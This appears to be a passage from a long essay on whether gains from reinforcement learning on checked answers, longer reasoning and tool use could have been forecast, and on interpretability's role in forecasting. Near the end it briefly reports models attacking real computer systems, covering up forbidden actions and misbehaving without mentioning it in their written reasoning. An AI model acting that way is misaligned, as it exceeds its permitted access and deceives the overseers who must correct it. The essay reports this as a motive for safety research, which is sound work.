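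The theory assumes that the pretraining text contains correct answers with some minimum frequency, and the proof covers only best-of-$N$. For the reinforcement learning algorithms in common use, the paper says only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary". The profile generally can't be computed, because it depends on the true distribution of the text. A forecaster has to count successes in samples instead, as Qu and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did.

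A more sweeping claim is that RLVR can never leave the base model's support, the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above zero. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, quote it as a theorem from the original version of a paper by Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), *The Invisible Leash?* With $q$ for the base model and $\pi_\theta$ for the trained one,

$$\mathrm{supp}(\pi_\theta) \subseteq \mathrm{supp}(q).$$

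The theorem holds because the model learns only from its own attempts, so a solution it never writes never earns a reward. The theorem does not apply when developers also supply solutions from elsewhere.

In practice this bound excludes almost nothing. A language model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities by exponentiating them, and an exponential is never zero. Every finite text therefore has some probability, as Wu and colleagues note in the current version of their paper, unless the sampler is set to discard unlikely tokens. The support of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, includes every correct proof that fits in its context, but nobody expects rewards alone to make it good at mathematics.

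A solution matters in practice only if a training run of realistic length is likely to find it. A solution with a probability of one in a trillion was in the base model's support, but R1-Zero's roughly four million attempts were very unlikely to produce it at that probability. The solutions a run is likely to find also change during training, as the model becomes more reliable at the individual steps.

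Wu and colleagues also work out an idealised version of the training for a single question. If the base model answers correctly with probability $c$, and training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $m$, the new success rate is

$$c' = \frac{mc}{1-c+mc}.$$

With $c = 0.001$ and $m = 999$, every correct answer becomes 500 times as likely and the success rate rises to 50%. The ratios between the correct answers' probabilities stay the same. Under this rule, pass@k cannot fall for any number of attempts.

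Real training does not follow the rule. Wu and colleagues compared a model from *ProRL* with its starting model, using thousands of attempts per question on most tests. The trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model had failed, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these changes are sampling luck, but most of the net loss probably comes from an effect the formula leaves out. All questions share the same weights, so an update for one question shifts the answers to others. These interactions depend on the network's internal structure, so they are a better target for interpretability than support is.

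Wu and colleagues compared two ways of training the same Qwen model on the same collection of problems. Fine-tuning on given solutions kept or widened the range of questions the model solved on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) measures how far reinforcement learning can make up for limited pretraining. The researchers took 8 to 11 checkpoints from each of four models, with 20 to 680 million weights, and divided fixed amounts of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the total was small, using most of it for pretraining gave the best results. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the total. For the larger models, however, more reinforcement learning barely changed pass@16, and further pretraining could raise it more.

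### Why writing steps down helps

Longer thinking can help even when the weights do not change, partly because of how the network is built. A transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, has a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once but can use only what the layers below it have computed. A longer input therefore adds more parallel computation without increasing the number of sequential steps.

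Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone lists the swaps to make:

| Instruction | Row of cups |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | C A B D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C A E D B |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | A C E D B |

If the model may write down the row after each swap, it needs only the previous row and one instruction to produce the next. It can follow 1,000 swaps by repeating this small operation 1,000 times. If it has to give the final row at once, it must work out the combined effect of all the swaps within its layers.

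The network can take a shortcut by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, each pair becoming one rearrangement, then combining those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. It can make all the combinations in a round at the same time, so 1,000 swaps take about 10 rounds and a million take about 20. If the list is long enough, a network of fixed depth runs out of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, turn this into a classification. The cups are a finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states (here the 120 possible rows). For an input of length $n$, the problems that a transformer can solve depend on how many intermediate steps it may write:

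| Steps written | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most those that need memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Every finite automaton, and some harder problems |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The claim that a transformer cannot simulate every automaton in one pass depends on a standard but unproved conjecture in complexity theory. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how the network rescales its activity. In a similar result, summarised in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues show that writing out steps lets a shallow network solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

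These theorems concern what a model could do with the best possible weights on inputs of unlimited length. If each layer could do one round of the shortcut, a model with a few dozen layers would have enough depth for any list of swaps that a person is likely to write. But the model may never learn the shortcut during pretraining, since updating one row at a time is probably much easier to learn. Merrill and Sabharwal cite evidence that GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent steps, which could result from either limited depth or a failure to learn the shortcut.

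A researcher who understood how a model updates the row after each swap could predict that it will follow longer lists of swaps when it is allowed to write out its steps. To predict how often it will succeed, the researcher would also need to know how often a single update goes wrong. If each update is correct 99.9% of the time, the model gets through 1,000 swaps in about 37% of attempts. If each is correct 99.99% of the time, it succeeds in about 90%. A difference in per-step accuracy that might be hard to see in the activations can therefore have a large effect on the success rate.

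Measured success falls roughly exponentially as problems get longer, as it would if the chance of an error were the same at every step. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five of DeepSeek's R1-distilled models on four kinds of task, such as adding long lists of numbers. In the curve they fitted for addition, the exponential part shrinks to 37% of its starting value after about 26 numbers for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, and after about 364 for the largest, with 70 billion. Doubling model size multiplied this length by about 1.6. The larger models' advantage was reliability, since they did not consistently use fewer tokens per solved problem.

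### What thinking time is worth

Forecasters who knew that longer thinking would help still had to estimate by how much. One way is to calculate how much pretraining a given increase in inference-time compute can replace. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes a rule of thumb that Villalobos and Atkinson published in 2023, before the reasoning models. Each technique they considered could cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of 10 while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of 10.

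Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, draws on that work and earlier research to suggest a formula in orders of magnitude, or factors of 10:

$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{pretraining} + 0.7 \times \text{inference}$$

By this rule, using 100 times as much compute per answer is equivalent to using about 25 times ($10^{1.4}$) as much pretraining compute. The coefficient is the midpoint of the usual range, which Ord puts at 0.5 to 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking used 10 to 20 times the tokens and was equivalent to about three times the pretraining compute. That gives a coefficient of 0.4 to 0.5, at or just below the bottom of Ord's range.

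Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, uses published benchmark results to estimate how much extra inference compute makes up for less training compute. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about $10^{25}$ operations used 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about $10^{24}$ used 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports that inference rises by 1.4 orders of magnitude when training compute falls by one, but the token counts give a ratio of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. The comparison pools models of different ages and designs, so the groups differ in more than training compute.

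Reinforcement learning seems to improve performance less than inference does for the same proportional increase in compute. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* traces the estimate to OpenAI's charts for o1, where 100 times as much inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Comparisons between OpenAI's later models broadly agree with the estimate, but Epoch AI thinks the true returns to reinforcement learning might be higher. If Ord is right, reinforcement learning brought large gains at first because developers started with so little that they could multiply the compute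 many times over, and further increases of that size will soon become impractical.

None of these rates holds indefinitely. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 open models and found that accuracy levelled off early on grade-school problems and much later on AIME and GPQA. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes how longer reasoning can even lead models to abandon correct answers. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found the same in agents, whose accumulated history interfered with solving problems they had solved under smaller budgets.

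Newer models can use larger token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave leading models between 5 and 100 million tokens per attempt on seven benchmarks. Scores on difficult mathematics, command-line tasks and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, were still rising well beyond the usual budgets. Evaluators typically allow about 64,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. In some conditions the researchers told the models whether each submission was correct, so part of those gains came from this feedback.

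An exchange rate measured on 2023 models therefore did not reliably predict where the gains would stop. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) reproduces part of the pattern by treating reasoning as a random search through the model's learned skills. In this theory, accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute, and reasoning can produce a sudden ability where larger models alone had stopped improving. To predict such a jump in a real model, a forecaster would need to know which skills the model has and how reliably it moves between them.

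### Tools put part of the ability elsewhere

A model with a code interpreter can obtain results it would almost never produce without one. Lin and Xu prove this with a random oracle, an imaginary box that returns an unpredictable but fixed string for each input. A model that can query the box gets the string at once, while a model without access must guess. A guess at a string of $m$ bits is right with probability $2^{-m}$, so at 256 bits no realistic number of attempts would succeed.

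This proof concerns access to information that a model could not work out in any amount of time. A model could in principle carry out each operation of ordinary code in text, so for code Lin and Xu compare lengths instead. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, whereas writing out every check takes many millions. So for any length limit, some problems are large enough that the program fits but the written calculation does not.

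They then trained Qwen3-8B to use a Python interpreter and tested it on 512 difficult competition problems, with 256 attempts at each. Of all the problems, 15.4% were solved only by the model with the interpreter and 1.8% only by the text-only model. The model with the interpreter stayed ahead at every number of attempts, unlike the text-only RLVR models that Yue and colleagues tested. It led even on problems that depend more on insight than on calculation, by about 9% at 256 attempts. In some solutions it used code to test a conjecture on many cases before attempting a proof.

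The comparison may overstate the interpreter's contribution. The tool-using model had been through reinforcement learning, while Lin and Xu label the other model simply as Qwen3 8B. Comparing two models with the same training, one with the interpreter and one without, would separate the interpreter's effect from the training's.

When a model solves 1,000 simultaneous equations with one call to a numerical library, the library supplies the method of elimination. The model's weights need only enable it to recognise the problem, write the call and use the result. Researchers could look for those abilities in an old model, but they would not learn from its weights which programs, databases or search engines it will have. Someone can also improve a tool after training ends, which changes what the model can do without changing its weights.

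### Is a forecast possible in principle?

The starting weights, a fully specified training method and the random choices made during training determine the trained model. If the tools and the way of running the model are also fixed, the distribution of its scores is determined too. In principle, a forecaster could therefore make a complete forecast by carrying out the whole procedure on a copy of the weights. Repeating it with different random choices would give the odds of each result.

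That is an experiment rather than a quick prediction, and there may be no faster way to get the exact result. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) describes a conjecture by the physicist Stephen Wolfram that, for most systems, nobody can find the state after $n$ steps without working through all the steps before it. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) notes that other computations have shortcuts. For example, one can add the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 by multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result.

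Even if no shortcut can predict the exact final weights of a training run, one may predict a score. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used a count of successful groups to calculate the odds that a run would learn a skill, without predicting any weights. It is not yet known which other results can be predicted from a summary like this. The signals that Duan tested were much weaker predictors of the size of the gain on a particular problem.

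No amount of computation on a model's weights can forecast the effect of a training method that nobody has specified. Karl Popper made a similar argument about history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that new knowledge influences the course of history, and that people cannot scientifically predict what they will only discover later, because they would then already know it. In the same way, nobody could have written out o1's training recipe in 2022 without already having worked it out.

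One reply is that people can often guess what kind of discovery is coming without knowing its details. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero combined rewards and thinking time in 2017. Ord describes how two copies of a network played 25,000 games while searching many moves ahead, and developers then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose. The improved network made the next search stronger. A forecaster could reasonably have expected someone to try this with language models, rewarding answers that had been checked as correct instead of games won.

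Theory is most useful for forecasts about broad classes of methods. If a method rewards only the model's own attempts, it can work only if some of those attempts can succeed. If a method lets the model write intermediate steps, long serial problems become feasible, provided the error rate at each step is low enough. Forecasters can draw these conclusions without knowing the exact method, but the conclusions hold only while developers stay within the class. For example, developers can get around a lack of successes by training on worked solutions from a stronger model, and they can replace a long written calculation with a code interpreter.

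Guessing the class of training method also leaves most of the numbers unknown. "Reinforcement learning on checked answers," for example, includes both a run that stalls because every attempt fails and R1-Zero's run of more than 8,000 steps.

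## Who forecast the reasoning models, and on what evidence

In hindsight, the step from AlphaGo Zero to o1 looks short, a matter of rewarding whatever passes a check and letting the system think for longer. Several people published parts of this argument before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Some reasoned from games, some from measurements on language models, and one had recently worked at OpenAI. Their forecasts are the main evidence on whether anyone could have predicted the new method and when it would arrive.

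### Forecasts from games

Hex is a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs to play it with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. A network suggests moves and judges positions, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead before each move. A developer can therefore get a stronger player by training the network for longer or by searching more positions per move. Jones found that ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much compute during play. If compute during play rises by a factor $r$, the equivalent factor in training compute is

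$$r^{\log 10/\log 15} \approx r^{0.85},$$

so a hundredfold increase in search was worth about 50 times as much training.

The effect of search was regular enough to extrapolate. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to part of Jones's data for one size of network, and the curve accurately predicted the rest. Training had always used 64 positions per search, so differences in strength came only from the amount of search during play.

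Jones's claim was about Hex, so a reader in 2021 who wanted to forecast language models from it had to assume that they would have some equivalent of tree search. A Hex program has a list of legal moves and a rule for who has won, but a language model has no list of sensible next thoughts and, for most questions, no rule for judging the answer. The Hex rate was also too high. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking would have been equivalent to multiplying its training compute by 7 to 13, instead of by about 3.

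In a February 2023 interview, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Noam Brown, then a researcher at Meta, applied the same idea to language models. He observed that laboratories were scaling up training while the computation used for each answer stayed fixed. The methods for using extra computation in poker and Go had been specific to those games. Brown expected "huge, huge gains" if somebody found a truly general method.

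Brown's evidence was his own experience with poker. Brown (2026) recounts in *RL for LLMs* that research groups entered bigger and bigger models in an annual competition between poker programs. In 2015, a program from Brown's group at Carnegie Mellon University played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) per 100 hands. According to TechCrunch (2025), Brown noticed that people think for a long time before acting in a tough situation. Brown's later program Pluribus reasoned during play and beat elite professionals.

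Brown identified what was missing 19 months before o1-preview, but did not give a method, a date, or a figure for the gains. The forecast was partly self-fulfilling, because Brown moved to OpenAI and became one of the architects of o1.

Brown was much less accurate about timing. A podcast summary from redpointai reports that in late 2021 Brown told Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that artificial general intelligence was more than a decade away. His main reason was the lack of a general method for scaling inference compute. OpenAI had a fairly general method less than three years later.

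It is still hard to say why the method arrived when it did. TechCrunch reports Brown's view that certain forms of reasoning AI could have come decades earlier, and that researchers had neglected the direction. But according to the hosts' notes to a June 2025 interview with Brown, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, reasoning could only have worked after GPT-4. These claims can both be true if the earlier systems would have been narrow, like the poker programs. The difference matters for interpretability because inspecting models might have shown that they were ready for the method, but not that researchers were neglecting it.

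### Forecasts from measured trade-offs

Other forecasters collected results from techniques that already worked. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, July 2023) examined five of them, including tree search, drawing many samples and prompting a model to reason in steps. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson thought each technique was worth about a factor of 10 in training compute, and that combining techniques could save a factor of 100 to 1,000. Companies with many customers had good reason to keep each answer cheap, so Villalobos and Atkinson inferred that existing models probably already had more capable versions that were too expensive to offer to the public.

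They expected much larger trades between training and inference compute on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. On such tasks, they thought a developer could usefully run inference with a million times as much compute and cut training compute by a factor of 1,000. They did not expect many economically important tasks to be like this.

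The basic exchange rate held up well in Ruiloba Portilla's later comparison of models on GPQA Diamond, but Villalobos and Atkinson did not foresee how reasoning itself would change. They treated step-by-step reasoning as either on or off, so they could not estimate how its benefit would grow with length. They also valued checkable answers for picking the best of many attempts, whereas RLVR uses the same checks as training rewards.

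In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (December 2023) reviewed a wider range of additions to finished models: tools, prompts, programs that organise a model's work, ways of choosing among answers, and better data for fine-tuning. They converted each benefit into a compute-equivalent gain, the measure Epoch AI later used for reasoning models. Most gains were above 5 and some above 20, while any extra training typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

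In one of their examples, a second model rated 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem, and the system submitted the best. With this help, a model with 6 billion weights beat a fine-tuned one with 175 billion, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. In another, DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode drew 1,000 times as many samples, which improved its results as much as increasing its training compute more than 100 times. Each order of magnitude in inference compute was therefore equivalent to at least two thirds of an order of magnitude in training compute, close to the 0.7 that Ord later suggested.

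A third example came close to RLVR. A model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, an interpreter checked the solutions, and the developers fine-tuned the model on the ones that worked. This took about 0.04% of the original training compute. Unlike in RLVR, the model could not learn from failures, and it did not learn to reason at length.

Davidson and colleagues predicted that researchers would find more such additions and combine them. They noted that many of these techniques work only once a model is large enough, and said they did not know how the gains would change with training compute or how far they could add up.

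o1's gain of about 9 on GPQA Diamond was ordinary by the standards of their review. Its breadth was more unusual, because they had found that such additions often help in only one domain, whereas reasoning models improved on most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison. They also gave no reason to expect the faster improvement that followed the initial jump, since a list of one-off gains can suggest how large a jump may be but not the rate of improvement after it.

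Their measurements were rough. They ran no experiments of their own, and one estimation method gave a gain of 1.2 million for a mathematics model that answered by majority vote, which they took as a sign that the method was failing. But their practical advice did not depend on precise numbers or on knowing the next technique. They suggested that developers keep a safety buffer by introducing protective measures at a capability level below the one they considered hazardous, to leave room for later improvements.

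### Forecasts from samples and from inside a laboratory

Wang and Zhou showed in February 2024 that existing models could reason without being prompted to. This result, which came from sampled behaviour, was another clue, but they did not present it as a forecast of a new training method.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had just left OpenAI, made the most specific forecast in the essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, three months before o1-preview. Aschenbrenner used "unhobbling" for changes that remove obstacles to a model using the abilities it already has. Models of the time could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of thought on a problem, comparable to a few minutes of human work. With millions of tokens, they might do the equivalent of months of human work. Aschenbrenner thought that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model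 to plan and to notice its own errors, because the model already had most of the raw ability.

Aschenbrenner estimated the size of the effect from work on board games like Jones's. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times as much thinking would help about as much as 1,000 times as much pretraining, very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This analogy was untested, and the gains from more thinking have so far been smaller than in Hex. Aschenbrenner also did not say which abilities would improve most. His description of the method was remarkably close, but readers cannot tell how much of it came from public evidence and how much from having worked at the company that was developing o1.

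### Forecasts that missed the change

Other people saw the same weakness and expected it to last. In December 2023, Willison (2023) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard as saying that nearly everyone agreed that "current LLMs are not a path to ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Howard compared the models to flexible, fuzzy search engines and said they lacked planning. The evidence was their failure on fairly simple problems and their rising cost.

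Howard's diagnosis was reasonable and similar to Brown's. Brown concluded that a general way to think for longer would bring large gains, whereas Howard took the gap as a sign of how limited the models were. A new training method does not strictly contradict Howard's statement, which was about the models of 2023. But anyone who extended it to language models in general would have missed what reinforcement learning could do with the same kind of base model.

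Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every major law on advanced AI, in force or in draft, assumed that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capabilities. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used a threshold of $10^{26}$. Ord describes how a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations, below both thresholds, might perform like one trained with $10^{27}$ if given 10,000 times as much inference compute.

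The lawmakers had not ruled out other sources of progress. The AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model based on its measured capabilities, and requires it to keep the criteria up to date. Caputo still expects regulators to rely mainly on the compute threshold, since they need some way to decide which models to examine.

Caputo's essay is also an example of overcorrection. Caputo took seriously the reports that pretraining was reaching its limits, while noting that others disagreed, and planned for progress to come mainly from other sources. But OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026.

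### How the forecasts compare

The table sets the forecasts against the three things that someone might have wanted to know in advance.

| Forecast | That a new method would arrive | When | How large the effect would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, April 2021 | No claim about language models | No claim | In Hex, 15 times the thinking replaces 10 times the training |
| Brown, February 2023 | Large potential if someone found a general method | No date | "Huge" |
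| Villalobos and Atkinson, July 2023 | Considered existing techniques only | No date | About a factor of 10 each, 100 to 1,000 combined |
| Davidson and colleagues, December 2023 | Yes, more cheap additions of many kinds | No date | Usually above 5, total unknown |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Yes, with reinforcement learning as a likely route | Within a few years | Perhaps as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 |

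Nobody in this group gave a narrow range of dates. The closest forecasts of the method came from asking what game-playing programs had that language models lacked, and the closest forecasts of the size of its effect came from measuring other techniques. None of the forecasters used a model's weights or internal activity.

The group also looks better than it should, because people remember forecasts that came true. In 2023, many researchers had a favourite idea for the next breakthrough, and few of those ideas became the basis of the next generation of models. Without a list of all the predictions, nobody can calculate how often an argument like Brown's succeeds.

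### What interpretability researchers hoped to forecast

Forecasting was an early aim of interpretability. In a 2021 paper on the structure of transformers, Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering models might help anticipate "the safety problems of powerful future models that have not yet been built" (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). Olsson and colleagues were concerned that harmful behaviour might appear as abruptly as induction heads do, and they hoped that studying one abrupt change closely would help with later ones.

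*A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collects 19 arguments for the field's usefulness, two of which concern forecasting. "Better prediction of future systems" means finding principles of how models work and how they change with scale, then extrapolating from them as people do with scaling laws. "Forecasting discontinuities" means estimating how likely a sudden change is, and perhaps catching one during training or before release. Nanda compiled this personal list in one to three hours. When a small discussion group rated the arguments, better prediction came seventh.

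Both arguments suit transitions within a training run, or larger models trained in a familiar way. They are harder to apply to a new training method, because the principles that researchers extract from old models may not describe what the new method does to them. One reader came closer to addressing this problem in the comments on Nanda's list. The reader had come to endorse better prediction above all the other arguments, and wanted researchers to find out how rewards shape a network's thinking. If a developer rewards a model for writing a certain line of code, the reader asked, "what does the ensuing gradient mean, statistically, across training runs?" A general answer, which researchers still don't have, would have been a large part of what a forecaster needed for RLVR.

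Nanda's list also drew a long rebuttal in August 2023. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* disputed, among other things, that interpretability is a good way to predict future systems. Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with two replies to it, by Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still listed better predictions about AI systems as work to be done. It was a joint agenda by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities.

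### Interpretability before o1

A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues of attempts to forecast what models will do lists no interpretability result from before o1 that predicted gains from RLVR or from longer reasoning. The earlier work it lists addressed other questions. In 2023, for example, researchers tried to forecast which passages of its training text a large model would memorise, using only what smaller models and partly trained versions of the same model could recite. Other researchers found that attention heads that track grammatical structure form before a model's grammar abruptly improves, but that improvement happens within one training run.

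This absence is weak evidence that such a forecast was impossible. The field was small, and most of its effort went into explaining how models did things they could already do. Its tools were also new. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (April 2024) described itself as the first comprehensive review and noted that the most accessible introductions were scattered across blog posts and lists. Researchers had only just applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of weights when o1-preview came out.

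Outsiders also had little to forecast, since OpenAI had not published its method. Employees had the method and the models, but they could learn more by running the training than by inspecting the weights beforehand. If any of them did use the models' internals to predict the results, they had no particular reason to publish their predictions.

Later attempts at forecasting are more informative than the absence of forecasts before 2024, because they test whether such forecasts can work. Zhang and colleagues had mature tools and a known method when they tried to predict the effects of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, but their predictions correlated only weakly with the results. This was a single attempt on a few models, so it does not settle the question.

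### Monitoring a run and choosing the data

Recent proposals for using interpretability during training mostly apply once a run is under way. Barez and colleagues suggest that developers monitor a quantity at successive checkpoints, such as how much of a circuit has formed. They would decide in advance what range is acceptable and what to do if the measurement falls outside it. They might then change the data or return to an earlier checkpoint, and test whether the unwanted ability comes back. No published system carries out this whole procedure at scale.

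A procedure of this kind could help with an abrupt transition if developers know what to measure. It cannot give any warning about a new method before the first run, because there are no checkpoints yet and a range chosen for the old method may not suit the new one.

Forecasting before a run has worked better when researchers know exactly what text the model will learn from. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits such as flattering the user or making things up. Before fine-tuning, researchers can measure how far a set of training texts points along one of these directions and flag data that would give the model the trait, down to individual examples.

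Persona vectors therefore let researchers use a model's internal activity to forecast what training will do. The same procedure is hard to apply to RLVR, because the model writes its own training text during training. A researcher could measure attempts sampled from the starting model, but its attempts change as it learns. Persona vectors also predict character traits rather than abilities, and a direction for flattery is useful only to someone who already suspects that flattery might appear.

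### What the laboratories want from interpretability now

The largest interpretability teams have since moved towards nearer goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team, including Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team said it would instead work on problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, and judge its progress by experiment.

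Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It spends more time investigating why models have misbehaved, for instance when they attacked real computer systems or covered up forbidden actions. It also wants to catch misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning, which is becoming more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps.

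The team still aims to make predictions, and Lindsey says that developers need interpretability to "anticipate how our training will shape model alignment in the future". This aim is narrower than the hopes of 2021 and 2022 because it covers how a model will be inclined to behave but not what it will be able to do. The forecasters also work for the company that plans the training, so they can know the method in advance, as outsiders could not with o1.

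Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes that full understanding is out of reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread early evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make the networks very hard to interpret. He attributes much of this apparent mixing to flaws in one old image model and to weak tools. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer made sense, but after ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. Cammarata says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, but he presents the wider argument as a working hypothesis.

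In response to Goodfire's recent work, testingthewaters praises its detail but points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques apply to those labs' unpublished designs. If they do, forecasters would have a much better description of the starting weights, but not of the training that follows.
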